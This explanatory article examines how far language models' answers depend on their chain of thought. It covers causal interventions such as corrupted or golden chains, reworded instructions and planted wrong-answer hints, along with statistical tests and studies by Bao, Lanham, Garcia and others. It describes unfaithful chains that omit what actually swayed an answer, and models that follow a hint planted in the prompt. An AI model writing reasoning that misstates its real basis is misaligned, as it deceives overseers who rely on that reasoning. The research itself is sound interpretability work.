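# How far a language model's answer depends on its chain of thought, and how both change with instructions and demonstrations

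## Instruction, reasoning and answer as causes and effects

A large language model continues a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate reasoning steps, called its chain of thought or chain, before it states a conclusion. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples that included reasoning before a new question, and large models imitated the pattern. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%.

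Developers have since trained models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 is one such reasoning-trained model. Much of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model receives a reward whenever its final answer passes an automatic check for correctness.

Sometimes a language model's chain of thought produces its answer. In other cases, the model would have given the same answer after different steps, and many cases lie in between. Readers tend to assume that the chain produced the answer, but they cannot tell from the text alone, because it can look identical either way. Experimenters therefore change one part of the text, keep the rest the same and see what happens to the answer.

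### One sum in three parts

The problem of finding the sum of 625126 and 542611, from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the instruction, reasoning and answer.

The instruction, Z, is everything the model is given before it reasons. Here it consists of a request to act as a math teacher and the question. It can also include demonstrations, which are worked examples with or without their reasoning. The chain, X, adds the columns from right to left: 6 + 1 = 7, then 2 + 1 = 3, and so on up to 6 + 5 = 11. The answer, Y, is the closing statement that the sum is 1167737. Experimenters score it separately from the chain because a model can write faulty steps and a correct total, or the reverse. For reasoning-trained models, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds a fourth variable, T, for the long exploratory "thinking" that comes before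 the steps the model presents.

When someone does this sum on paper, the question determines the column sums and the column sums determine the total, so a mistake in one column makes the total wrong. Bao and colleagues treat this causal chain as the ideal and ask how closely language models follow it.

### Why people took the chain to be the cause

The gain in accuracy was the obvious reason to prompt a model for a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues also called the chain an "interpretable window" into the model's behavior that suggested how the model might have reached its answer. In the same sentence, they added that nobody could yet fully characterize the computations behind an answer.

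They also read chains by hand. Of 50 correct GSM8K answers from LaMDA 137B, another Google model, all but one or two followed from sound reasoning (the paper's main text counts two exceptions, its appendix one). Of 50 wrong answers, 54% came after chains with major errors of understanding or coherence, and the rest after chains with smaller errors. Good chains and right answers therefore tended to occur together, but that could be because easy questions produced both.

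Better evidence came from an ablation, an experiment that removes or moves one component to see what it contributes. Wei and colleagues rewrote the demonstrations so that the answer came before the reasoning, and the gain from the chain almost disappeared. They reasoned that the order should hardly matter if the chain helped only by calling up relevant knowledge. LaMDA 137B scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary prompting, 14.3% with the chain before the answer and 6.1% with the chain after it. On a toy task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, the corresponding scores were 49.0%, 99.6% and 50.2%. Replacing the chain with a row of dots gave 6.4% on GSM8K, so room for extra computation did not explain the gain either.

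This was a good experiment for 2022, and it establishes that the additional correct answers depended on writing the steps first. It provides much less evidence about the answers the model could already get. On the easiest one-step arithmetic problems, LaMDA 137B scored 73.2% without a chain of thought and 76.2% with one. The model could evidently solve most of those problems without a chain, and average accuracy under the two prompts cannot show whether it still did so when a chain was present.

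### Why the architecture leaves a second route open

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer computes each new token from the tokens before it, using a mechanism called attention that lets each position draw on every earlier position but no later ones.

When the model writes the last digit of 1167737, it can copy the 7 from the line 6 + 1 = 7 in its chain, or get the same digit by adding the 6 and the 1 in the question again. It can still attend to the question after writing the chain, and ordinary training does not prevent this, because pretraining rewards a correct prediction of the next token and RLVR rewards a correct final answer, however the model arrived at it. Bao and colleagues describe such a model as a full connection by default, meaning that the answer may depend on everything to its left, though on a particular task the model may behave as if some of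 the connections were missing.

A model may also use several routes to an answer at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model finding the square root of 144, which might simultaneously recall the fact, run a procedure and match the problem to similar ones. Without one route, another can still supply the answer. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models and may not carry over in detail. More recently, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found, consistent with this, that a set of features inside a model had similar effects on its answers through reasoning and through direct retrieval. A model may even hold an answer that researchers can read from its internal activity before it writes the first step.

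The chain of thought is therefore not guaranteed to affect the answer, but a model may still rely on it for a given question, so researchers have to measure its effect.

### Interventions and how to score them

In an intervention, written do(·), an experimenter changes either the instruction or the chain while holding the other fixed. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an answer among cases where the chain happened to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when the experimenter inserts x. The difference matters because a chain that the model produces itself depends on the question, and inserting a chain removes that dependence.

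An experimenter can intervene on the chain by supplying a golden chain, which is correct throughout, or a corrupted chain, which contains deliberate errors. The experimenter can intervene on the instruction by changing the demonstrations, adding a misleading hint or paraphrasing it. One paraphrase in Bao and colleagues' experiments is an instruction to tackle a math problem like a chef following a recipe. The experimenter then pastes the old chain under the new instruction and has the model write only the answer.

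The average treatment effect (ATE) is the change in average accuracy that the intervention causes:

ATE = E(Y | do(X)) − E(Y)

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each expectation E is an accuracy. When the treatment is a new chain, the instruction stays constant and the ATE is E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z). When the treatment is a new instruction, the chain stays constant and the ATE is E(Y | X, do(Z)) − E(Y | X). If golden chains raise a model's accuracy from 70% to 90%, the ATE is 20 percentage points.

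Some of any difference will be noise. Since the model answers the same questions before and after the intervention, the results come in pairs, and Bao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which suits paired data. Let b be the number of questions that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Questions that stay right or stay wrong don't affect the statistic. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, corrupted chains turn 40 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. The ATE is −5 points and the statistic is 25²/55, or about 11.4. The statistic would exceed 6.63 by chance only one time in a hundred, so the effect is significant at the 1% threshold that Bao and colleagues chose.

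If b and c are both 30, the ATE and the statistic are both zero, even though 60 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A flip is any change in the answer to a single question, including a change from one wrong answer to another, which does not affect accuracy. The average effect can therefore be near zero when many answers flip, and a study that reports only averages will not show these flips.

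### Four causal patterns

A test on the chain and a test on the instruction have four possible combinations of results, which Bao and colleagues number as types I to IV.

| Type | What the answer depends on | Change the chain, keep the instruction | Change the instruction, keep the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, causal chain | Chain only | Accuracy changes | No detectable change |
| II, common cause | Instruction only | No detectable change | Accuracy changes |
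| III, full connection | Both | Accuracy changes | Accuracy changes |
| IV, isolation | Neither | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Suppose an experimenter alters the tens column of the earlier sum so that the chain reads 2 + 1 = 8. In type I, the model carries the error into its total and writes 1167787. In type II, it still writes 1167737, because the instruction produced both the chain and the answer, and the answer does not depend on the chain. The chain works as an explanation that the model writes before its answer. Type III mixes the two, and was the most common pattern in Bao and colleagues' measurements, occurring in 10 of 24 model-task pairings.

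A model can be classed as type IV even if its answer depends on the question, because a paraphrase changes the wording of the instruction but leaves the numbers 625126 and 542611 as they were. A model that ignores its chain and adds the two numbers directly will show no effect in either test and be classed as type IV, as will a model that guesses at random. A finding of "no direct effect of the instruction" therefore applies only to the wording, demonstrations or hints that the experimenter varied, not to the question itself.

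Bao and colleagues note that the classification holds only in the sense of statistical significance, so the types also depend on a threshold. The sizes of the two effects are more informative than the type, because with enough questions a very small direct effect becomes detectable and turns a type I result into type III without any change in the model.

### Splitting an effect in two

A new instruction can change the answer in two ways. It can lead the model to write a different chain, which then leads to a different answer; this is the effect through the chain. Or it can change the answer that the model gives after the very same chain, which is the direct effect of the instruction. Both appear in one equation:

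P(Y | do(z)) = Σₓ P(x | z) P(Y | x, z)

The probability of answer Y under instruction z is calculated by multiplying the probability of each chain x that the model might write under z by the probability of Y given both x and z, then adding up the results. The instruction affects the answer through the chain by changing P(x | z), and directly by changing P(Y | x, z). In type I, P(Y | x, z) reduces to P(Y | x), because the answer doesn't depend on the instruction once the chain is given. In type II, it reduces to P(Y | z), and since the chain probabilities sum to one, the chain drops out of the equation.

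An invented example with two kinds of chain, sound and unsound, makes this concrete. Under wording A the model writes a sound chain 80% of the time, and under wording B 60% of the time. Its answers are right 95% of the time after a sound chain and 30% of the time after an unsound one. Then:

- Wording A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82
- Wording B: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69

Wording B lowers the model's accuracy by 13 points, entirely by changing its chain of thought. Given the same chain, the model is equally accurate under either wording.

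Suppose wording B also reduces the share of correct answers after a sound chain to 75%. Accuracy falls to 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.57. Of the 25 points lost, 13 come from wording B's effect on the chain and 12 from its direct effect on the answer. An experimenter who compared only the two accuracies, 82% and 57%, could not separate these effects.

The split into a 13-point loss through the chains and a 12-point direct loss depends on the order of the changes. If the direct change comes first, the model keeps the chains of wording A but answers as it does under wording B. Accuracy is then 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.66, a direct loss of 16 points, and switching to wording B's chains lowers accuracy by only 9 more. The total is 25 points in either order. The loss through the chains is 4 points smaller in this order because sound chains raise accuracy less when the model answers as it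 does under wording B. No calculation can prove that those 4 points belong to one route rather than the other.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates this problem with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken while on it. To isolate the natural direct effect, one would give the drug but keep each patient's aspirin at the level they would have taken without it. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) defines a separate direct effect for each level of the treatment, which again raises the question of order.

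Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated from the same starting point, but an experimenter can run a language model on a question under wording A, run it afresh under wording B, and paste the chain from one run beneath the instruction from the other. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, do this with hints in the prompt and track the probability of the hinted answer. They measure both effects from the original, unhinted prompt, so the two need not add up to the total. In the example above, their method would give losses of 13 and 16 points, which together are 4 points more than the model actually loses.

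### Cause, faithfulness and stability

Writers on the subject often treat three separate questions as one: whether the chain of thought causes the answer, whether it is faithful (meaning that it states what actually led the model to its answer), and whether the answer stays the same when somebody rewords the question. A result on one of these does not carry over to the others.

A chain can cause an answer without being faithful. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, where the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model might copy that sum into its last step and answer 32. If the last step were corrected to 30, the answer may well change to 30 too, which would show that the step caused the answer. The chain would still be unfaithful if it didn't mention that the wrong sum came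 from the prompt.

How serious this failing is depends on what one requires of a faithful chain. Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard by requiring sound reasoning, causal relevance and disclosure of all the relevant causes. A chain that openly reported a bad shortcut would fail on soundness. Zaman and Srivastava ask for alignment between the text and the computation that mattered for the decision, and they would call a chain that omits the false line incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They argue that any account in words must compress a computation that is spread across the whole network, so it will always leave something out. That seems right, but whichever term is used, the omission is equally unhelpful to a reader who wants to know whether a planted line swayed the answer.

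On the looser definition, a chain can also be faithful without affecting the answer. A model might add the columns internally, reach 1167737, and write a chain that describes the column sums accurately. Changing that chain would not change the answer. Barez and colleagues would not call it faithful, because they require a justification to affect the conclusion.

Stability under rewording is another separate property. In the invented example, before wording B had its further harmful effect, the model's answers depended only on the chain, as in type I, but the model still lost 13 points when the wording changed because its chains got worse. A model that ignores its chain and adds the two numbers directly could be perfectly stable.

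## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six reasoning tasks

Bao, Zhang and colleagues first reported the experiment behind the four causal types in 2024, in *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners*. They published it in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, under the title *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* They tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. All four are older than the reasoning-trained models, so the results are now of historical interest. But the study's weaknesses matter as much as its results, because researchers still corrupt chains of thought and measure the effect on accuracy.

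### The tasks and the interventions

Two of the six tasks are arithmetic. For the interventions, each model added 500 pairs of six-digit numbers and multiplied 500 pairs of three-digit numbers. The third task uses 500 word problems from GSM8K. The other three test logical reasoning with 600 ProofWriter puzzles, which take five steps of deduction from made-up facts and rules; 204 FOLIO problems, which experts wrote to resemble real situations more closely; and 600 LogiQA questions from verbal reasoning exams.

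GPT-3.5 did not need a chain of thought for every task. It got 96.2% of the six-digit sums right when it answered directly and 67.4% when it reasoned first. On GSM8K, reasoning first raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 74.8%.

To separate the chain from the answer, Bao and colleagues put the model's own chain back into the prompt and asked for an answer. Accuracy in this control condition is the baseline for every intervention. On most tasks, GPT-3.5 scored about the same in the control as when it wrote the chain and answer in one pass. On Addition, however, its accuracy rose from 67.4% to 78.2%, with the chain and the instruction unchanged. Comparisons with the control are still fair, but this increase of about 11 points came from the procedure alone and is larger than several of the effects the procedure was meant to measure.

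The golden chains came with the datasets for four of the tasks; FOLIO and LogiQA had none. To make corrupted chains, Bao and colleagues replaced numbers with random digits in the mathematical tasks and negated the last third of the statements in the logical ones. Negating the first or middle third instead made no significant difference. When they swapped names or shuffled the steps, the models usually started a new line of reasoning instead of using the chain, so they kept the corruptions that the models responded to. This is a reasonable way to test whether a chain can affect an answer, but it overstates the effect of a typical error.

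The experimenters had GPT-4 write the new instructions. They told it to give the model a different role, such as chef, detective or judge, change the sentence structure, "add more interference" and keep the output format the same. The rewordings are not strict paraphrases because they add distracting material. In the last intervention, the experimenters added a sentence to the instruction that began "I think the correct answer is" and gave a wrong answer. For arithmetic, this was the right answer with one digit changed, and for multiple choice it was a wrong option.

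### Sums and word problems

GPT-3.5 behaved in nearly opposite ways on Addition and GSM8K.

| Condition | Addition | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Own chain, ordinary instruction (control) | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Golden chain | 76.8% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted chain | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| Own chain, reworded instruction | 53.2% | No detectable change |
| Own chain, wrong answer planted in the instruction | 22.8% | 74.6% |

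On Addition, GPT-3.5 did no better with a perfect ("golden") chain of thought than with one full of random digits. Rewording the instruction lowered its score by 25 points and the planted answer lowered it by 55, even though its chain stayed the same. With a golden chain in the prompt, the planted answer still lowered the score by 57 points. This pattern is type II, in which the answer depends only on the instruction.

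The sum from the previous section, 625126 + 542611, is an example of this. GPT-3.5 wrote the first two columns correctly, but in the hundreds column it added 5 and 6 instead of 1 and 6. It then got 8 for the hundred thousands and 6 for the millions, so a total assembled from its columns would begin with 68. Its actual answer, 1163737, matches the correct total, 1167737, in six of the seven digits, which it can hardly have got from its chain.

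Bao and colleagues suggest that the model learned to go straight to the total because training data contain many sums with their totals but few worked column by column, except in elementary textbooks. That fits the 96.2% accuracy for direct answers. They also attribute the lower accuracy with a chain of thought partly to errors that propagate from step to step. This fits less well with their own interventions, in which correcting the steps did not help. Something else about the longer prompt or its template must have interfered with an ability GPT-3.5 already had.

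On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's answers depended almost entirely on the chain of thought, which makes this a type I case (chain only). Its accuracy was 100% with a golden chain, but it got only 9 of 500 questions right with a corrupted one. Neither the rewording nor the planted answer affected its answers.

ProofWriter falls in between and is an example of type III. A golden chain raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 52% to about 78%, while a corrupted one lowered it by 9 points. Even with the golden chain, which put every necessary deduction in the prompt, the reworded instruction lowered accuracy by 17 points and the planted answer by 13. When the model had only its own chain, the planted answer lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Multiplication shows the same difference (15 points with the golden chain, 4 without). The direct effect of an instruction thus depends on which chain the experimenter holds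 fixed, partly because accuracy has less room to fall when the model is seldom right.

The effect also depends on how drastic the rewording is. In the first version of the study, Bao and colleagues described the change of instruction as a change of role, from math teacher to detective, chef or judge. On ProofWriter with a golden chain, changing the role lowered GPT-3.5's score by only 0.3 points, while GPT-4's rewordings lowered it by 17. On Addition, the drops were 13 and 25 points, respectively. A model may therefore look insensitive to its instruction only because the change was mild.

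### The types across models and tasks

Four models and six tasks make 24 pairings. Type I occurs in 4 of them, type II in 5, type III in 10 and type IV in 5.

| Model | Addition | Multiplication | GSM8K | ProofWriter | FOLIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | II | IV | III | III | II | II |
| Llama 2 70B | III | III | III | III | IV | IV |
| GPT-3.5 | II | III | I | III | I | III |
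| GPT-4 | II | I | I | III | IV | IV |

In the first version of the study, Bao and colleagues interpreted this pattern as larger models tending toward type I. In the published version, they concluded that a larger model alone does not bring the causal structure closer to the ideal. The published interpretation is better, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each have two type I tasks and neither Llama model has any. Bao and colleagues also report that demonstrations strengthen the causal structure, while supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback weaken it.

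Some of the labels need care because a pairing counts as chain-dependent if any test on the chain is significant, in either direction. Llama 2 70B was 12.6 points less accurate at addition with a golden chain than with its own, and this counts toward type III just as an improvement would. The instruction also has more chances to show an effect, since it has up to four tests (two interventions, each under two chains) and the chain has at most two. GPT-4 on ProofWriter is type III rather than type I because of one result out of four, a 6-point loss from the planted answer when the chain was golden.

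### Right answers after wrong chains

Bao and colleagues also checked how often the chain and the answer disagreed when they did not intervene. For the arithmetic tasks, they had a model convert each chain into equations and compared these with the reference equations. For the other tasks, two of them read 200 chains each. The percentages below are shares of all responses.

| Task | GPT-3.5: wrong chain, right answer | GPT-3.5: right chain, wrong answer | GPT-4: wrong chain, right answer | GPT-4: right chain, wrong answer |
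|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 64.8% | 0% | 74.4% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1.2% | 16.6% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProofWriter | 28.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| FOLIO | 12.5% | 0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| LogiQA | 11.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

On Addition, over 60% of GPT-3.5's responses and 74% of GPT-4's combined a wrong chain with a right answer. GPT-3.5 reached the correct total after 324 of its 487 wrong chains (67%), and GPT-4 after 372 of its 373 (99.7%). The comparison with golden equations is strict, since a single misplaced digit should make a chain wrong. But a model cannot guess a six- or seven-digit total, so the right totals must have come from somewhere other than the faulty steps.

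The logical tasks differ from the others because a model can often guess the right answer. ProofWriter and FOLIO questions have three options and LogiQA questions have four, so blind guesses would be right 33%, 33% and 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right after 38% of its wrong chains on ProofWriter, 23% on FOLIO and 17% on LogiQA. Luck could account for most of these mismatches, so the model need not have reached the answer by a route missing from its chain.

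A chain of thought can also count as wrong because it skips a step. In one ProofWriter puzzle, GPT-4 had to decide whether Charlie is furry. It deduced that he is nice and big, then applied a rule about people who are nice and rough without stating that all big people are rough. Its conclusion was correct, and most readers could fill in the missing step.

For GSM8K and the logical tasks, the readers counted a chain as wrong if it failed to deduce the correct answer where it could have. This rule makes a right chain with a wrong answer almost impossible, so the zeros in the table are less informative than they seem.

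On Multiplication, the mismatches are instead correct chains with wrong answers, and they do not show that the model ignored its chain. Counting mismatches is therefore a poor substitute for intervening on the chain. For example, GPT-4 multiplied 858 by 624 and correctly found the partial products 3432, 17160 and 514800, but added them up to 533392 instead of 535392. The final addition counts as part of the answer, so the response is classed as a correct chain with a wrong answer even though the model clearly used its chain. Corrupting the chains cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on Multiplication from 45.4% to zero, which also shows that its answers depended on them.

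### What a missing effect can mean

Bao and colleagues mark a causal link as "false" when none of the relevant tests reaches the 1% threshold. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that this is not enough because a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. As *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also points out, a result that misses the threshold may reflect a true absence or a real effect in too small a sample, or it may be ambiguous.

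Corrupted chains lowered GPT-4's accuracy on FOLIO by 4.9 points, or 10 questions out of 204, but the loss was not significant. If 13 answers went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic would be 10²/16, or 6.25, just below the 6.63 required for significance. The 99% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 10 points to roughly no change. GPT-3.5's loss on LogiQA was smaller, at 4.0 points, but it was significant because that test had 600 questions. Claiming that the chain does not matter on FOLIO would require an equivalence test, one of the remedies that Halsey recommends. This means choosing a margin in advance, perhaps 2 points either way, and showing that the whole confidence interval lies inside it.

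All five type IV results are open to this objection or a related one. Four come from FOLIO and LogiQA, which have the fewest tests because they lack golden chains. The fifth is Llama 2 7B on Multiplication, where the model got 1 product in 500 right. A corrupted chain could not visibly lower that accuracy, so "isolation" here reflects the model's inability to multiply.

Models with the same label can also behave very differently. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both type I on GSM8K. Corrupted chains lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 72 points, but GPT-4's fell by only 1.6 points, which was not significant. GPT-4 is classed as type I only because golden chains raised its accuracy from 94.8% to 100%.

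GPT-4 still did much better on GSM8K with a corrupted chain in the prompt than with no chain. It got about 93% of questions right with the corrupted chain and 49.6% when it answered directly. It may have kept the plan of the solution and corrected the numbers, or it may have reasoned afresh before answering. A small drop after corruption shows that the model withstood those particular errors, but not that its answer was independent of the chain.

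### A wrong number to copy

GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.2% to 1.8% when the digits in its chain of thought were replaced with random ones. The model may simply have copied its answer from the end of the chain, which for a word problem normally computes the number that the question asks for. Random digits make that number wrong. So although the drop looks like the study's best evidence that a model reasons through its chain, the answer may depend only on the chain's last line.

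Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested small open models by varying the reasoning steps and the final line ("The answer is ...") separately. For Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, the final line affected the answer far more than the steps did. The model got all 300 GSM8K problems right when both were correct, 95% when only the steps were corrupted, and 40% when only the final line was wrong. In most of its errors in that last condition, it gave the wrong number from the final line.

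In a further test, Garcia corrupted the last third of the chain. This lowered the same model's score by 76 points when the chain contained an answer line and by 4 points when it didn't. Larger models copied less often. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, followed a wrong final line in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so in 1%.

This is a preprint by one author, and some of its manipulations had unintended effects. In one, a sentence that replaced the answer line led Phi-3-mini to put a minus sign on 58 of 100 answers. The experiment that combines right and wrong steps with right and wrong final lines does not rely on such a sentence, and the differences it found are too large to dismiss.

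The argument applies to some of Bao and colleagues' results better than others. It applies most strongly to GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Their observation that errors early in a logical chain hardly mattered also fits a model that relies mainly on the end of the chain, and GPT-4's resistance to corrupted chains fits the decline of copying in stronger models. Multiplication is a counterexample. The chain lists partial products but not the total, so GPT-3.5 had no final number to copy, yet corrupted chains still reduced its accuracy to zero. On that task it must have been computing with the numbers in the chain.

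Copying may also have increased the difference between the first two tasks. A word-problem chain tends to end with the answer, which the model can copy, while an addition chain gives one digit at a time and the model has to assemble them. The word-problem chain is therefore easier to follow, regardless of how well the model adds.

It would help to always measure accuracy on the question alone first, as Garcia proposes, because a model that can answer without a chain will seem robust to any corruption. GPT-3.5's 96.2% on direct addition would have been a warning of this. It would also help to corrupt one step and cut off everything after it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does, so that the model has no later answer to copy.

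### Flips that cancel

Flips in opposite directions cancel in both the ATE and McNemar's statistic. If a reworded instruction turned 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right, out of 500, both numbers would be zero. Bao and colleagues' method would detect no effect, although 24% of the questions changed between right and wrong. Both numbers would still be zero in a larger sample with the same proportions.

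The two claims in this example correspond to two null hypotheses described in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014). Neyman's is that the average effect is zero, and Fisher's is that the effect is zero for every individual. Fisher's implies Neyman's, but not the reverse. McNemar's test compares only the numbers of flips in each direction, so it cannot support the claim that an instruction leaves every answer unchanged.

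When GPT-4 received a reworded instruction on Multiplication, its accuracy fell by 4.4 points, a net loss of 22 questions out of 500, which was not statistically significant. More answers than that must have flipped between right and wrong, with some flips cancelling others. The test statistic is 22² divided by the total number of flips, and it falls below the significance threshold of 6.63 only if there were at least 74 flips, about 15% of the answers (slightly fewer if the experimenters used a corrected form of the test). Bao and colleagues nevertheless class this pairing as type I, with no direct effect of the instruction. Some of these flips may be noise, since a model can answer differently when it receives the same prompt twice. Measuring how many would require repeating the unchanged prompt.

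Medical researchers face the same problem, but it is harder for them to solve. *What's the Harm?* (2022) assigns each patient an individual effect: +1 if a treatment turns a bad outcome into a good one, −1 if it does the opposite and 0 if it makes no difference. A trial leaves the share of patients harmed partly unknown, but an experimenter with a language model can count the flips in each direction. Publishing these counts, b and c, alongside the ATE would take no extra work.

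Finer scores can also pick up changes too small to flip an answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) corrupts the chain and records how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* divides a chain into units and estimates how much each contributes to the log probability of the text that follows.

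## One wrong step inserted into a correct chain

Bao and colleagues corrupted many parts of a chain at once. A more targeted test is to alter one step of a correct chain, delete everything after it and have the model continue from there. If the model then reaches a wrong answer, the altered step probably caused the error. If it still answers correctly, it did not need the original step, though it may have relied on the new steps it wrote afterwards.

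### Cutting the chain short, adding mistakes and rewording it

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports an early version of this test. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains per question, averaging four sentences each, and altered them in several ways.

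The researchers first cut each chain after every sentence and asked for an answer at that point. To add mistakes, they had a version of the model without chat training rewrite one sentence incorrectly. The chat model then wrote the rest of the chain and gave its answer in a new turn. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two and correctly got 7.2%. The altered sentence changed 24% to 20%, and the model went on to get 6%, which was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

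Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the chain came before the cut or mistake. They used the area above the curve as a score, which is 0 if the answer never changes. For added mistakes, the score was 0.52 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.07 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The model relied more on its chain for AQuA, where it got 28% of questions right without one, than for ARC Easy, where it got 96% right.

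The accuracy gain from a chain was a poor predictor of this reliance. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet the score for added mistakes was 0.31, the second highest. Many answers must have changed with little effect on average accuracy, as happens when newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

In another test, a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of a chain did not come from information hidden in its exact wording. Replacing the chain with dots removed the benefit, as Wei and colleagues had already found on GSM8K.

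Researchers still use these tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four, and Zaman and Srivastava use a variant of the last one that replaces the whole chain with a single ellipsis.

### Scores that partly track accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. To save computation, they used a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. They took frequent matches as a sign that the chain was a justification after the fact. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model's two answers matched more often than those of a 13-billion-parameter model. Answers also matched more often on easier addition problems than on harder ones.

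But a model's answers with and without a chain can match for reasons unrelated to the chain. The largest model was right on 96% of ARC Easy questions either way, so its two answers had to match on at least 92% of them. A weak model's answers may match because it tends to choose the same letter regardless of the question.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, ran the same comparison on three families of open models. To correct for a model's tendency to pick certain answer letters, they divided the share of matches by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the score before the correction and 74% after. They concluded that the score is too crude a measure of faithfulness.

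Their correction creates part of that correlation. Suppose every question has four options. A model that always picks (A) has a match rate of 100% and keeps its letter in 100% of shuffles, so its corrected score is 1. A model that is always right also has a match rate of 100%, but it keeps its letter in only about 25% of shuffles, so its corrected score is about 4. The correction therefore tends to make the score rise with accuracy. The objection still holds without the correction, because two sets of nearly perfect answers can hardly differ.

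Bentham and colleagues did not test inserted mistakes, and their objection applies less directly to tests that use them. Garcia's advice to first measure accuracy without a chain still holds for these tests.

### Continuing from a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, set out to measure how recovery changes with difficulty. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They tested it on GSM8K, on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They kept only the questions that Gemma answered correctly in at least three steps. For each one, they did the following:

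1. They chose a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain.
2. They put an error into it.
3. They deleted every later step, including the answer.
4. They had the model continue from the altered step until it reached an answer.

In the paper's example, someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the original step gives a total of 8. The altered step changes the number bought to 7, for a total of 12. The model can then ignore the error and continue with 8 apples, follow it and continue with 12, or correct it explicitly by pointing out that the problem gives 3, not 7.

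For GSM8K, the errors were changed numbers or operators. For MMLU and BBH, they were claims in words, such as a wrong answer stated confidently, a false analogy or a reversed conclusion. The experiment produced 21,238 continuations that could be classified.

| Task | Accuracy before any error | Followed the error | Corrected it aloud | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
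| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |

The less accurate Gemma was on a task, the more often it followed the error. The same pattern appears within MMLU, where every question has four options and the errors are of the same five types. Gemma got 93% of high-school psychology questions right and followed 7.5% of the errors. In college mathematics, it got 36% right and followed 52.2%. The pattern has exceptions. For example, Gemma was more accurate in high-school macroeconomics than in clinical knowledge (82% against 75%), but it also followed errors more often (23.4% against 18.4%).

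### Which labels depend on the judge

Jia and Mu used another language model, Claude Haiku, to classify the cases that simple rules could not settle. Whether a continuation was classed as ignoring an error or correcting it depended heavily on the prompt given to Haiku. Across four versions of the prompt, the share classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% of the 15,336 continuations that ended in a right answer.

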